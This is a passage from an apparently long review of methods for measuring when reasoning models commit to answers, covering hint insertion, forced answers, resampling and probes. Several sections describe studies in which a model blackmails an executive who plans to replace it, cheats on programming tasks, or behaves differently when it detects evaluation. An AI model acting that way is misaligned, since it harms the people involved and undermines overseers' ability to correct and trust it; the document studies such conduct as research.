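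In early runs, the model would either end its reasoning immediately or start the next paragraph with a word such as "Wait" or "But" and return to what it had been doing. Mahdavi and colleagues made three changes:

- They rewrote each hint in the model's own style.
- They opened it with a statement that the reasoning was unfinished, usually followed by questions to answer.
- For the next 200 tokens, they blocked the marker that ends reasoning and a list of words such as "wait", "but" and "however".

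They report that these changes made the model use hints more often, but they count results by problem and give no rate per hint. The model solved 768 problems without a hint and 1,362 with at least one. On the other 370, it ignored or contradicted every hint until the budget ran out. Hints therefore failed on 21% of the problems that needed them, even with all three changes in place. The share of individual hints that the model ignored could be higher, because it may have ignored several before using one.

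These were helpful hints on problems the model had failed to solve. Many of the problems asked for a proof, so there was no final answer to commit to. Ignoring an inserted hint doesn't by itself show that the model had settled on an answer, since it may have been sticking to its approach.

In a hint experiment, blocking "wait" and "but" would remove words the model uses to reject a suggestion, so the hint-following rate would be measured on a model with part of its self-correction disabled. The runs without the hint would need the same block, or the comparison would mix the effect of the hint with the effect of the missing words.

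### Effects of position

The effect of an insertion can also depend on its position in the trace for reasons unrelated to commitment. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, tested this with true information. They gave three reasoning models mathematics and programming problems with altered or missing details, then inserted the correction at points between 10% and 90% of the trace. The models had to use the correction to answer correctly.

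Accuracy generally fell as the correction came later, with losses of up to 60%. The models often carried on without the correction after expressing doubt that it was genuine, so the loss alone doesn't show that they were committed to the original version of the problem. Wu and colleagues therefore added a few sentences in the model's voice, stating that it had verified the update came from the user. This removed the loss completely on the two easier mathematics sets. The prefixes were the same with and without the added sentences, so the earlier reasoning had not made those answers impossible to change. The sentences helped less on competition mathematics and programming, where commitment may explain some of the remaining loss.

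An insertion can also change the answer without containing any information about it. When Wu and colleagues inserted only a request to hurry, some models stopped reasoning almost immediately on the harder problems, and accuracy fell by up to 30%.

Tang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *ConciseHint*, repeatedly inserted a reminder to be concise. On graduate-level science questions, Qwen3-8B scored 56.5% when the reminder went at the beginning of the most recent stretch of reasoning and 55.7% when it went in the middle. When it went at the end, right where the model had to continue, accuracy dropped to 43.0% and the average response shrank from 3,820 tokens to 1,550. In the paper's examples, the model either finished its reasoning or repeated what it had just written. With a reminder every 64 tokens, Qwen3-4B scored 45.3% on competition problems, compared with 67.0% when the reminders became less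 frequent as the trace grew.

A hint inserted at a cut sits in this sensitive position. If it makes the model stop early, a continuation that was meant to be free becomes close to a forced answer. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* found a 59-point difference between free continuations and forced answers for the same insertion. This is another reason to record how much the model writes after the cut. The neutral control sentence also has to go in the same place as the hint.

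Studies disagree about whether early or late text has more influence. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports that models followed a wrong answer in 59% of cases when it was the last step of the reasoning, but in only about 2% when it was in a header above the question. If models favour the most recent answer, a late hint could seem influential even when the reasoning before it had settled on a different answer.

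*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) found the opposite when models judged answers accompanied by someone else's reasoning. Qwen3-8B accepted 61.0% of answers when false statements came at the start of the reasoning and 86.0% when they came at the end. The judge had not written the reasoning, so its own progress towards an answer cannot explain why early errors mattered more. If a hint has less effect when inserted later in a trace, that might also be due to something other than the model's progress towards an answer.

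*Reasoning or Retrieval?* (2025) found that the hint's position made little difference. Across four models, a misleading hint succeeded 1 to 6 percentage points more often at the end of the reasoning than at the beginning. The tasks in these three studies differ too much to support a general correction for position.

A better experiment would hold position constant. For example, an experimenter could insert the same hint halfway through two groups of traces, one in which 95% of unhinted continuations from that point reach the same answer and one in which only 55% do. If position alone determined the effect, the hint should multiply the odds of the hinted answer by about the same factor in both groups. A smaller factor in the first group would suggest commitment, provided the two groups' questions were similarly difficult.

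### The missing experiment

No published study appears to insert the same hint at many depths in a trace, sample many continuations from each cut, and sample continuations without the hint from the same prefixes, though some come close.

| Study | Inserted text | Depths per trace | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hao and colleagues | Instruction to omit an item | One, at or near the start | Later depths |
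| *[Postmortem] CoT Edit Resistance Experiments* | Fake final answer | Several | Unhinted arm and repeated sampling |
| *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* | Wrong number | One | Other depths in the same trace |
| Wu and colleagues | True correction | Five | Misleading hint and unhinted arm at each cut |

*Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (Li and Goyal, 2025) used part of this design. It inserted the beginning of a trace about a different question into a model's reasoning at five depths, from the start to 80% of the way through. On mathematics questions that all 15 models could solve, the models recovered 74.9% of the time on average. Recovery ranged from 29.3% to 98.4%, so models evidently differ a great deal in how they handle foreign text. The model with the best ordinary mathematics score recovered only 33.4% of the time. The inserted text did not point to an answer, so the study does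 not measure how often models follow a hint.

*Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) includes the sampling that the other studies lack. It took failed attempts at competition problems, cut each trace at ten evenly spaced points, and sampled 16 continuations from each point without adding anything. In the examples shown, the success rate was high at early cuts, then dropped sharply and stayed low. Part of that drop comes from selecting only traces that ended in failure.

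This would become the missing experiment with two changes: adding a hint to a second set of continuations, and choosing traces without regard to their endings. It would take 320 continuations per trace, or 480 with a neutral control. With 16 continuations per arm, the margin of error for a hint effect at a single cut could be as large as ±0.35. The experiment could therefore show how the average effect changes with depth, but not where an individual trace becomes committed.

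## Whether models treat inserted text as their own reasoning

If a hint changes the answer early in a trace but not late, it seems natural to conclude that the model committed somewhere in between. That conclusion assumes that the model would take the same sentence equally seriously at both points. As a simplification, write the hint effect at cut $k$ as a product,

$$e_k = u_k \times g_k,$$

where $u_k$ is the share of continuations that take the hint into account at all, and $g_k$ is the hint's effect on the answer within that share. Only a fall in $g_k$ is evidence of commitment. Suppose $g_k$ stays at 0.50, but $u_k$ falls from 0.90 to 0.15 because a professor's opinion looks stranger the longer the model has been reasoning on its own. The hint effect then drops from 0.45 to 0.075. With a threshold of 0.10, the answer would count as committed, although the hint still works as well as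 before whenever the model considers it.

If a model ignores the same share of insertions at every point in the trace, the error is smaller. The curve keeps its shape but sits lower, so it crosses the threshold too early.

Macar and colleagues call inserted text on-policy if the model could plausibly have produced it from the preceding text, and off-policy otherwise. A professor's opinion added at the cut is off-policy because the question doesn't mention a professor. Such text can also cause the opposite error, making a settled answer look open, because it can influence the model more than anything the model would have written itself.

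Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, tested models of 7 to 70 billion parameters that had learned from DeepSeek-R1. When asked, most of the models could tell that a piece of reasoning addressed a different question. But when the same text was inserted into their own reasoning, they tended to continue it, and their accuracy fell sharply. When only the first tenth of an irrelevant trace was inserted, larger models recovered less well than smaller ones. Ending the inserted text with "But wait, let me think again" helped considerably when the reasoning was incorrect but little when it was irrelevant.

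Okcu and colleagues found a similar effect when they paired the prompt for one decision with reasoning the model had written for another, in which it chose a different action. When forced to choose immediately, the model gave the action from the borrowed reasoning an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, depending on where the reasoning was cut, and the action it had originally chosen for the actual prompt only 0.13 to 0.17. The forced choice prevented the model from generating further reasoning that could address the mismatch, so the effect might have been weaker if the model had been allowed to continue freely.

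Unexpected text may also make a model less certain about its next token, whatever answer the text recommends. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. They gave five chat models responses to the same 20 prompts, some written by the model itself and some by the others. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own text. The gap in entropy between a model's own text and the others' text was near zero in models of about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats (units of entropy based on natural logarithms) at about 70 billion. Part of the effect came from an internal signal that tracks how unlikely the latest token was.

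If reasoning models behave the same way, an unexpected hint could make the continuation more variable, and some answers would change for that reason alone. A neutral control sentence corrects for this only if it is about as unexpected to the model as the hint.

### The same meaning from four sources

Macar and colleagues compared on-policy and off-policy text directly. In their scenario, a model handling a company's email learns that an executive is having an affair and will replace it that afternoon. In some traces, the model blackmails the executive. In a related scenario, the model may expose private information by whistleblowing. The researchers inserted sentences that might discourage such behavior by expressing doubt, raising an ethical concern, suggesting a pause or asking about alternatives.

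The experimenters wrote some of these sentences themselves and took others from other models' traces, from the same model's traces in other contexts, and from resampling. To resample a sentence, they had the model write a batch of possible next sentences from the prefix, compared the meanings numerically, and kept candidates close to the meaning they wanted, such as doubt. The model could therefore have written the resampled sentence at that point, even though the experimenters chose its meaning.

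The local effect was measured by comparing the 128 characters before the inserted sentence with the 128 after it. The model could continue as if the sentence weren't there, acknowledge it without changing its plan, or change its plan.

| Source of the sentence | No effect: blackmail | No effect: whistleblowing | Acknowledged: blackmail | Acknowledged: whistleblowing | Plan shift: blackmail | Plan shift: whistleblowing |
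|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resampled | 11.4% | 7.1% | 21.1% | 5.5% | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 14.0% | 10.7% | 7.5% | 64.7% | 78.5% |
| Same model, other context | 27.6% | 17.8% | 10.3% | 4.5% | 62.0% | 77.8% |
| Other models | 26.1% | 25.7% | 9.7% | 3.8% | 64.2% | 70.5% |

The model ignored resampled sentences less often than sentences from any of the three off-policy sources, and the difference in final behaviour was much larger. Off-policy sentences changed the rates of blackmail and whistleblowing very little, while resampled sentences reduced them by up to 100% for some targets. The experimenters inserted the sentences at the five most influential positions in each trace, but random positions gave a similar pattern.

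The local effects don't explain this difference. In the blackmail scenario, resampled sentences shifted the plan only 3 to 5 percentage points more often than the others. The comparison also has no baseline of continuations without an insertion, so it doesn't show how often the model would have changed its plan anyway.

Resampled sentences may work better because they are more relevant to the surrounding reasoning, rather than because the model wrote them. One handwritten insertion reads "Actually, I'm not sure about this", which doesn't specify what is in doubt. In a resampled example, the model has just guessed that the woman the executive is seeing might have his passcode, and the new sentence is "However, that's speculative." This rejects a specific idea, and the model turns to a different plan. Sentences the same model wrote in other contexts are also less relevant, which may be why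 they did no better than handwritten ones.

Macar and colleagues also had an AI agent write sentences while seeing the probabilities the model gave them. These sentences still had less effect than resampled ones, so making a hint probable is not enough to make it equivalent to the model's own reasoning.

The local pattern reversed on mathematics problems, where resampled sentences had no local effect in 32.3% of cases, compared with 9.2% for handwritten ones. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on context than a change of strategy does. A resampled sentence may also seem to have no effect because the model was already likely to continue that way. A second measure disagrees with the first, since resampled sentences had the largest average local effect on a scale from 0 to 5, at 3.84 compared with 3.49 to 3.59 for the others. The weak influence of foreign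 text in the blackmail scenario therefore may not carry over to exam questions with a professor's hint.

### Content that returns after removal

When an experimenter replaces a sentence in a trace, the model may still generate the same content later. Suppose a model rules out the Hohokam as an answer because they lived in the wrong region. If the experimenter removes that sentence and resamples, the same point may appear three sentences later. The answer then stays the same, and the experimenter may wrongly conclude that the point was unimportant.

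Macar and colleagues measure this tendency as resilience. They resample from the position of a sentence and search the new text for the sentence closest to it in meaning. If the match is close enough, they resample again from that sentence. A sentence's resilience is the number of rounds its content survives.

In the blackmail scenario, statements about the model's own survival had the lowest resilience in all four models, lasting about one to four rounds. Removing them completely barely changed the outcome. Sentences that planned the blackmail had larger effects. Macar and colleagues take this as a sign that the decision comes from finding leverage and forming a plan, not from a stated wish to survive.

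The estimated effect of the planning sentences is probably too high. The experimenters used only continuations in which their content never returned, and a continuation that never plans a threat will rarely end in one, so part of the estimated effect comes from selecting those continuations. The near-zero effect of the survival statements is harder to explain this way.

Resilience also depends on how much text follows the removed sentence. The search takes the best match among all later sentences, so a longer continuation is more likely to contain a close match. A sentence removed early may seem more resilient than one removed late for this reason alone. Comparing sentences at similar depths avoids the problem.

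In hint experiments, resilience can show whether a rejection of the hint depends on one sentence or on everything before it. If the point about the region keeps returning over many rounds, the earlier text leads the model to it in many different ways. That would be evidence that the model has committed to rejecting B, though not necessarily to choosing A.

### When foreign text worked better than resampling

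Researchers who edited reasoning traces to steer models' behaviour in 2026 found the opposite ranking. Their settings included a similar blackmail scenario, cheating on programming tasks, and a model that behaved differently when it detected an evaluation. They compared three ways of intervening while the model was reasoning:

- Resampling: when a listed phrase appeared, such as "leverage" in the blackmail scenario, they returned to the text before it and regenerated until the phrase was gone, for up to ten attempts.
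- Targeted substitution: they replaced the listed phrase with a prepared steering text.
- Random insertion: they added the same steering text at random places, on average about every tenth of the trace.

Random insertion generally worked best, except in the cheating setting, where targeted substitution did better. Resampling was ineffective throughout, even with more interventions per trace.

Macar and colleagues selected new sentences for a meaning they wanted, such as doubt about the plan, while the steering researchers only rejected wording they did not want. A model barred from writing "leverage" can still write that the executive would do anything to keep his affair secret. Most of the rejected phrases disappeared after one or two attempts, but the researchers found that the new text often expressed the same intention in other words. Resilient content would be expected to reappear this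 way, so the failure of their resampling doesn't contradict its success in *Thought Branches*.

The results for foreign text are harder to reconcile, since inserted sentences had almost no effect on blackmail in one experiment and a useful effect in the other. The steering text was more direct. In the evaluation setting, for example, it stated that the model was in real use and not being evaluated, whereas many of the sentences in *Thought Branches* expressed only vague doubt. The steering method also allowed several insertions in one trace. Either difference could explain the results, and testing the same sentences once and repeatedly in both setups would show which matters.

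Like the steering text, a professor's hint names a particular answer. The weak effects of vague handwritten doubts are therefore not a reason to expect every foreign hint to fail.

### Recognition when asked

If models can tell that someone has edited their reasoning, they might discount the edit. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested whether four open-weight models could detect such edits: GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B. The models answered science, general-knowledge and competition mathematics questions. The experimenters altered half of the traces, so guessing would be right 50% of the time, and warned the models that someone might have changed their reasoning.

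The models' accuracy at detecting changes to a trace was usually only modestly above chance, and often not significantly so, whether they judged a complete trace or had to report a change while continuing a partial one. Even when the experimenters deleted the second half of a trace, most results on the science and general-knowledge questions were no better than chance. The models did about as well with another model's traces as with their own, so they were probably looking for oddities in the reasoning rather than departures from their own style.

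In another test, Napa and colleagues told the models what kind of change had been made and asked them to locate it. On the general-knowledge questions, the models located an irrelevant inserted step in 42.5% to 89.5% of cases, but a deleted or paraphrased step in only a few percent. When the inserted step was related to the problem but did not follow from the preceding text, the models did much worse than chance at detecting changes. A professor's opinion about the mound builders is related to the question, so these models might not recognise it as an insertion, although they might still notice its sudden appearance.

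Some closed models are better at recognizing inserted text. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*. They asked eight models about everyday preferences, such as indie games or blockbusters, and kept only the questions that a model answered the same way in all seven phrasings. They then inserted text arguing for the other option into the model's output and had the model continue from it. After the model answered, they asked whether someone else had written any of its earlier text.

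Claude Opus 4.5 flagged 9% to 35% of these insertions, depending on their position, and none of its own unaltered responses. The table lists flagging an insertion separately from resisting it, where resisting means that the final answer did not follow the inserted preference.

| Place of the insertion | Flagged | Flagged but followed | Resisted without flagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 34% | 11% | 25% |
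| Opening of the answer | 35% | 28% | 12% |
| Earlier turn of the conversation | 9% | 4% | 28% |

Flagging and resisting were almost unrelated across models. When another model rephrased the insertion without changing its argument, the three Claude models in the study flagged it much more often but resisted it about as often as before. Resistance depended mainly on whether the insertion contradicted the model's usual preference. Claude Opus 4.5 also resisted much more when it held that preference more consistently, but its flagging rate stayed about the same.

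This is mildly reassuring for hint experiments, because a model that doesn't follow an insertion usually seems to be returning to an answer it already favoured, not rejecting text because someone else wrote it. But the model favoured that answer before it wrote any reasoning, so its resistance doesn't show that it committed to an answer during the trace.

The rates for inserted reasoning may not apply to real traces. Wang and colleagues couldn't edit the hidden reasoning of closed models, so they put the inserted reasoning in the visible response, between the markers that normally enclose reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5's explanations for flagging such text cited an unusual structure in 97% of cases, mostly the visible marker. An insertion in a native trace would lack this cue. The three open-weight models in the study almost never flagged an insertion in the main test, and DeepSeek V3 flagged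 none of the insertions rewritten in pirate dialect. Explicit recognition therefore seems a smaller concern for hint experiments, which mostly use open-weight models.

How often a model flags inserted text also depends on how the question is worded. Claude Opus 4.5 flagged 95% of insertions in its reasoning under the most favourable wording. Warning the model before it answered raised flagging by 24 to 28 percentage points and resistance by 17 to 45. Asking about insertions in advance would therefore change the behaviour that a hint experiment is meant to measure.

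### Reactions without being asked

Models report insertions much less often when nobody asks. Napa and colleagues found that models detected insertions no better than chance in early tests without a warning. Wang and colleagues replaced assistant turns in ordinary conversations and told 14 models only to continue. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever remarked on the inserted text unprompted, and they did so rarely. When asked about the same kind of material, several models distinguished original turns from replaced ones at rates well above chance.

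*Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) tested how models react, unprompted, to a more disruptive change. As 19 open-weight models answered simple factual questions, a program replaced every "the" they wrote with another word, such as "scarf", and each model had to continue from the altered text. Three of the 19 models also judged the replies.

Depending on the model, 1% to 46% of replies included a remark that a word was out of place. Fewer than 0.1% of all replies included a statement that someone had substituted a word. The remarks usually attributed the odd word to a typo, the model's own joke or a mistake in the user's question. Between 62% and 97% of replies became incoherent, became repetitive or kept returning to the odd word.

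In all 19 models, tokens after a substitution were on average less predictable than those in an unaltered answer. Cetoli interprets this as the model registering the change internally. A simpler explanation is that text with "scarf" in place of "the" is harder for any reader to continue, even one with no sense of having written it. The size of the rise in unpredictability also didn't predict how often a model commented on the word. GPT-OSS-20B had the largest rise and commented in 13% of replies, while Qwen2.5-14B had a rise a third as large and commented in 46%.

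These substitutions are far cruder than a hint, and they altered answers instead of reasoning traces. Still, they show that a change can disrupt a model's text without the model commenting on it, so the lack of a comment is weak evidence that the model accepted an insertion.

### Checks for a hint experiment

An experimenter can measure how unexpected a hint is at each cut. For a hint of $m$ tokens $t_1, \dots, t_m$, the average log-probability is

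$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \ln P(t_i \mid Q, C_{1:k}, t_{1:i-1}).$$

Measuring the probability the model assigns to the inserted hint takes one pass through the model and no sampling. If this probability stays level while the hint's effect falls, the effect is less likely to be falling because the hint seems increasingly out of place. If the probability falls too, the cause may be commitment itself, because a model that has ruled out B will assign a lower probability to any sentence favouring B. Measuring the neutral sentence about the professor helps separate these two explanations. If both sentences become less likely at the same rate, the mention of the professor seems out of place. If only the hint becomes less likely, the cause is probably the option it names.

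To test whether the result depends on the hint's wording, the experimenter can write several paraphrases, some in the style of the model's own traces, and use the same set at every cut. If the commitment point moves by ten sentences between paraphrases, it reflects the wording more than the model.

Wang and colleagues reduced flagging by having the model that wrote the insertions imitate five of the target model's responses. For Claude Opus 4.5, flagging rates fell from 34%, 35% and 9% to 6%, 0% and 0%. Resistance also fell, but by less. The raw input needs checking too. In another of their tests, the software left hidden formatting tags in some messages, and Claude Opus 4.5 cited them as a sign that the text was foreign.

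Sampling hints from the model itself is a stricter check. The experimenter samples many next sentences at the cut and keeps those that favour B. If one sentence in 100 does, finding at least one with 95% probability takes about 300 samples. Late in a trace there may be none, which is also informative. Sampled hints fit the text equally well at every cut, but their content varies more than a fixed hint's. An early one might give a fact about the Hohokam, while a late one might only raise the question of whether to reconsider B. If the effects of fixed and sampled hints drop at the same cuts, the drop probably isn't due to the fixed hint being foreign to the model.

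Finally, the experimenter can count the continuations that contain an open rejection of the hint, and sort them by whether they object to its source ("No professor was mentioned") or its content ("the Hohokam lived too far west"). More objections to the source at later cuts would suggest that the hint is losing its effect because it looks foreign, while more objections to the content would fit commitment better.

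Such counts miss silent rejections. In about 40% of the continuations where Claude Opus 4.5 resisted an insertion, it moved to the preferred answer without acknowledging the inserted position. Continuations that reject the hint should also stay in the denominator of the hint-following rate. A model may reject a hint because its answer is settled, so dropping those cases would remove some evidence of commitment and make the hint look more effective than it was.

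## Resampling without a hint and forcing an early answer

Experimenters can avoid the problems of foreign hints by adding no hint and either letting the model continue freely from a partial trace or forcing it to answer early. Neither method shows whether a hint could still change the answer. But researchers have applied both to thousands of traces, and the two methods often place commitment at different points in the trace.

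### Where the methods come from

Forced answers became a standard test with *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), in which Lanham, Chen and colleagues gave eight sets of multiple-choice questions to a 175-billion-parameter chat model. They cut each trace after every sentence, asked for the answer, and checked whether it matched the answer after the complete trace. The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. The traces averaged only four sentences, so there were few places to look for a commitment point.

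In a second test, an early form of the insertion design, Lanham and colleagues replaced one sentence with a mistaken version and let the model continue reasoning from there. They scored both tests from 0 to 1, where 0 means the answer never changed. The algebra problems scored 0.44 when the trace was cut short and 0.52 when it contained a mistake, and the easiest science questions scored 0.02 and 0.07. Scores were higher with a mistake on all eight question sets. This might mean that a model can already have an answer available and still change it after a bad step. But the test didn't include continuations from the same points without a mistake, so some of the changes may be ordinary variation between continuations.

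Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, resampled GPT-3.5's responses at single tokens, using seven tasks with about 30 questions each. At every token, they sampled 30 continuations from each alternative that had a probability of at least 5%. They then used a statistical test to detect sudden changes in the final answers. They found at least one in 63% of responses on a task about joining the last letters of names, in 43% on exam questions, and in none on a task about tracking coin flips.

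In one response, the model had to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972. Robin Tunney, the correct answer, was the most common outcome until the model wrote the name Mia Sara. From then on, nearly all continuations gave Mia Sara as the answer. Other sudden changes came at seemingly trivial places, such as an opening bracket.

Free continuation can produce curves with abrupt jumps even without a hint. The follow-up study by Bigelow and colleagues found that many apparent jumps were noise, but some large ones remained. With 200 continuations for each alternative token, jumps of more than 0.15 between neighbouring points appeared on 35 of 100 questions, and jumps of more than 0.20 on 21.

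### Which sentences matter

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) applied both methods to the same traces, working sentence by sentence rather than token by token. They used the 14-billion-parameter model later used in the transplant experiment, and ten mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem, they took one correct and one incorrect trace, averaging 144 sentences. At each sentence, they sampled 100 forced answers and 100 free continuations.

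For free continuations, they compared the answers that follow a sentence $S$ with the answers that follow when the model writes something with a different meaning in its place:

$$\text{importance}(S) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A \mid \text{a sentence unlike } S)\;\big\|\;p(A \mid S)\,\big].$$

Here $A$ is the final answer, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they become more different. For forced answers, the comparison is between the distributions just before and just after the sentence.

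Forced answers changed most at sentences that carry out a calculation, while free continuations changed most at sentences that make a plan or reconsider something.

One problem is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The reasoning in the trace first points to 20, because the number has five digits and each corresponds to four binary digits. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 needs only three. Once the trace includes a plan to check the leading digit, free continuations will probably reach 19, but a forced answer may stay at 20 until the model has worked out the correction.

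Single spikes in these curves may be sampling noise, especially in traces this long. The average for each sentence type is more reliable because it pools many sentences.

### Eight continuations against one forced answer

Wang and Zhu made the largest direct comparison of the two methods. They tested Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B, each with its reasoning mode on and off, and GPT-OSS-120B, mainly on 500 competition-style mathematics problems. They cut one trace per problem at nine depths, from 10% to 90% of its length, and sampled eight free continuations at each. They also forced one answer at each cut, generating at most 64 tokens and always choosing the most likely next one.

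For Qwen3-32B with reasoning on, 70% of the problems were recoverable at the 10% mark, meaning that at least six of a problem's eight continuations were correct. Only 34% of the forced answers were correct. The difference was larger for GPT-OSS-120B, which had average success rates of 92% for free continuations and 22% for forced answers.

The abstract gives a 42% failure rate for forced answers on the recoverable problems, but this seems to use the wrong denominator. The 208 failures are 42% of all 500 problems, but about 59% of the roughly 350 recoverable ones. Elsewhere, Wang and Zhu put the gap for this model at 41 or 54 percentage points instead of 36. The gap is clearly large, but its exact size is uncertain.

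A forced answer reflects the forcing phrase as well as the prefix. On 100 of the problems, Wang and Zhu tried five phrases with the same model at the 10% mark. Between 5% and 41% of the forced answers were correct, depending on the phrase, compared with 80% success for free continuations.

### What the total-variation bound shows

Wang and Zhu explain the gap with total-variation distance, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of outcomes. If $a^*$ is the correct answer, then for any given prefix

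$$P_{\text{free}}(a^*) - P_{\text{forced}}(a^*) \;\leq\; d_{\mathrm{TV}}(P_{\text{free}}, P_{\text{forced}}) = \max_A \big|P_{\text{free}}(A) - P_{\text{forced}}(A)\big|.$$

The inequality holds because the set containing only the correct answer is one of the sets $A$, and the largest difference over all sets is at least the difference for that set.

In one of their cases, the model has to find the square root of $f(f(f(f(1))))$, where $f(x) = 2^x$. Applying $f$ four times gives 2, 4, 16 and 65,536, and the square root of 65,536 is 256. After a tenth of the trace, all eight free continuations ended on 256, but the forced answer was 4. The estimated probability of 256 is 1 for free continuation and 0 for the forced answer, so the estimated distance is 1, its maximum.

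The bound doesn't identify the cause of the difference, since it would hold for any two procedures that give the correct answer at different rates. Wang and Zhu attribute the difference to the forcing phrase, which they argue puts the model in an unfamiliar position and distorts what it would otherwise produce. The large effect of the wording supports this explanation. But 4 is also the value after two of the four steps (they mislabel it as $f(1)$, which is 2), so the model may not have finished the calculation. They classify about 30% of the failures as recognizable intermediate results of this kind.

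On 50 problems, forced answers improved from 32% correct 2% of the way through the trace to 91% correct halfway through, while free continuations stayed at about 90% throughout. The model may have been completing the calculation, or the phrase used to force an answer may have fitted the text better as the trace neared its end.

### Recoverable does not mean decided

A model that continues freely from a partial trace can redo the reasoning. In Wang and Zhu's experiment, continuations from the 10% mark were about as long as the text they replaced, so the model had plenty of room to solve the problem from the beginning.

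The paper's control suggests that this often happened. Qwen3-32B attempted the same solvable problems eight times each with no prefix, and its majority answer was correct for 87.6% of them. Continuations from the 10% mark were correct 89.0% of the time, and those from halfway 94.0%. A majority vote and an average success rate are not quite comparable, but the first tenth of the trace evidently added little. On graduate-level science questions, the figures were 71.5% without a prefix, 73.4% from the 10% mark and 77.3% from halfway.

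The control does not support Wang and Zhu's argument that the prefix contains an answer the model has already computed. If a model can solve a problem without a prefix, its success from a short prefix reflects the problem more than the prefix. The success rate was already about 90% at the 2% mark, after roughly 60 tokens, when the model may have done little more than restate the question.

They also replaced 30% of the tokens in the prefix with random ones. At the 10% mark, this lowered success only from 97.5% to 94.8%, which they take as a sign that the answer is deeply embedded in the model's state. But the drop would also be small if the model didn't need the prefix. At the halfway mark, the same damage lowered success more, from 97.8% to 88.5%, so by then either the model relied somewhat more on the text or scrambling it did more harm.

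The same caution applies to the average commitment points. For Qwen3-32B with reasoning on, they ranged from 13% of the trace on the easiest problems to 32% on the hardest. Since the earliest cut was at 10%, an average of 13% means most of the easiest problems passed at that cut. Many might also have passed at a cut of 0%, before the model wrote anything.

Agreement later falls from 81% halfway through the trace to 68% at the 90% mark, which is harder to explain. Wang and Zhu suggest that further reasoning can disturb an answer that was already correct. They found 29 problems on which Qwen3-8B's trace reached the right answer and then replaced it with a wrong one, and on which an early exit would have kept the right answer.

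Reversals alone should not lower the average, because under the martingale property gains in some traces balance losses in others. But that property does not hold when traces are cut at a percentage of their final length. A cap on the length of continuations may also have contributed. In one analysis, Wang and Zhu mention a cap of twice the remaining length. For an average trace of 2,878 tokens, that leaves about 576 tokens at the 90% mark, so a continuation that begins another round of checking could run out of tokens. If the cap also applied to the science questions, it is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because GPT-OSS-120B's success on them rose from 71% to 81% between the first and last cuts.

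### A forced answer after every sentence

Scalena and colleagues used only forced answers to find where a model commits. They tested GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-14B and a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model on two sets of mathematics problems, a set of logic puzzles and the same graduate-level science questions. After every sentence of the reasoning, they forced an answer and recorded the model's preferred answer and the probability of that answer's first token. They read this probability directly from the model, so their probability curves contain no sampling error.

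A first token can be misleading. If the final answer is 49 and the model's current guess is 420, both may begin with the token "4". Scalena and colleagues discarded traces where this happened, about 9% of the total.

On the main mathematics set, GPT-OSS-20B's confidence was usually close to either its value before any reasoning or its final value. Across 3,119 traces, the largest rise in confidence at a single sentence was a median of 4.6 times the second largest.

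They call the sentence with the largest rise the commitment boundary. On average, it came after 13–23% of the trace for Gemma 4 and after 43–68% for GPT-OSS-20B, depending on the question set. Its position varied more between models than between question sets.

Sentences beginning with words such as "wait" and "but" were about as common after the boundary as before it, even though the forced answer had stopped changing. Counting such words is therefore a poor way to tell whether the answer could still change.

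### How strong is the boundary?

To test the boundary, Scalena and colleagues corrupted numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's traces on competition mathematics, shifting each chosen number by 1 to 5. In one arm, they kept only the text up to the boundary and corrupted numbers in it. In the other, they kept the complete trace and corrupted only numbers after the boundary. They then made the model answer.

| Share of numbers corrupted | Answer preserved, corruption before the boundary | Answer preserved, corruption after the boundary |
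|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The difference is large, but the arms also differ in how much uncorrupted text remains. The model can still read all the intact reasoning that led to the answer when the corruption comes after the boundary, but has only the damaged part when it comes before. A fairer comparison would keep the complete trace in both arms and corrupt the same number of figures on each side.

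The later text may still affect the answer, since 28% of the answers changed when half its numbers were corrupted. The model may have had an answer at the boundary but still been able to change it if later calculations contradicted it.

The filter that Scalena and colleagues applied to their traces also limits the result. It excludes questions that the model answers correctly without reasoning, where the answer might have been available from the start. It also excludes traces in which reasoning leads the model to a wrong answer, and those traces matter most in a hint experiment.

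They then trained probes to find the boundary by using the model's activations at the end of each sentence to classify whether it had no confident guess, a temporary guess or its final answer. For GPT-OSS-20B on held-out mathematics traces, the probe detected the boundary at or soon after its location in 92% of cases, including 27% at the exact sentence, and too early in 6%. The probes also worked on the logic and science questions despite being trained only on mathematics, though one model's probe fired too early in up to 21% of traces on some sets.

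Stopping GPT-OSS-20B when the probe first detected a final answer saved 39% of the reasoning tokens and kept 89% of the original accuracy. Waiting for five such detections in a row saved 26% of the tokens and kept 98% of the accuracy. The probes were trained on labels from forced answers, so their success shows that activations can predict the forced answer, but it isn't independent evidence that the model has committed to an answer.

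Scalena and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They say their boundary concerns the answer the model would give if stopped, that the forcing phrase pushes the model towards an answer, and that later text may have functions their test doesn't measure.

### When forcing fails to stop the reasoning

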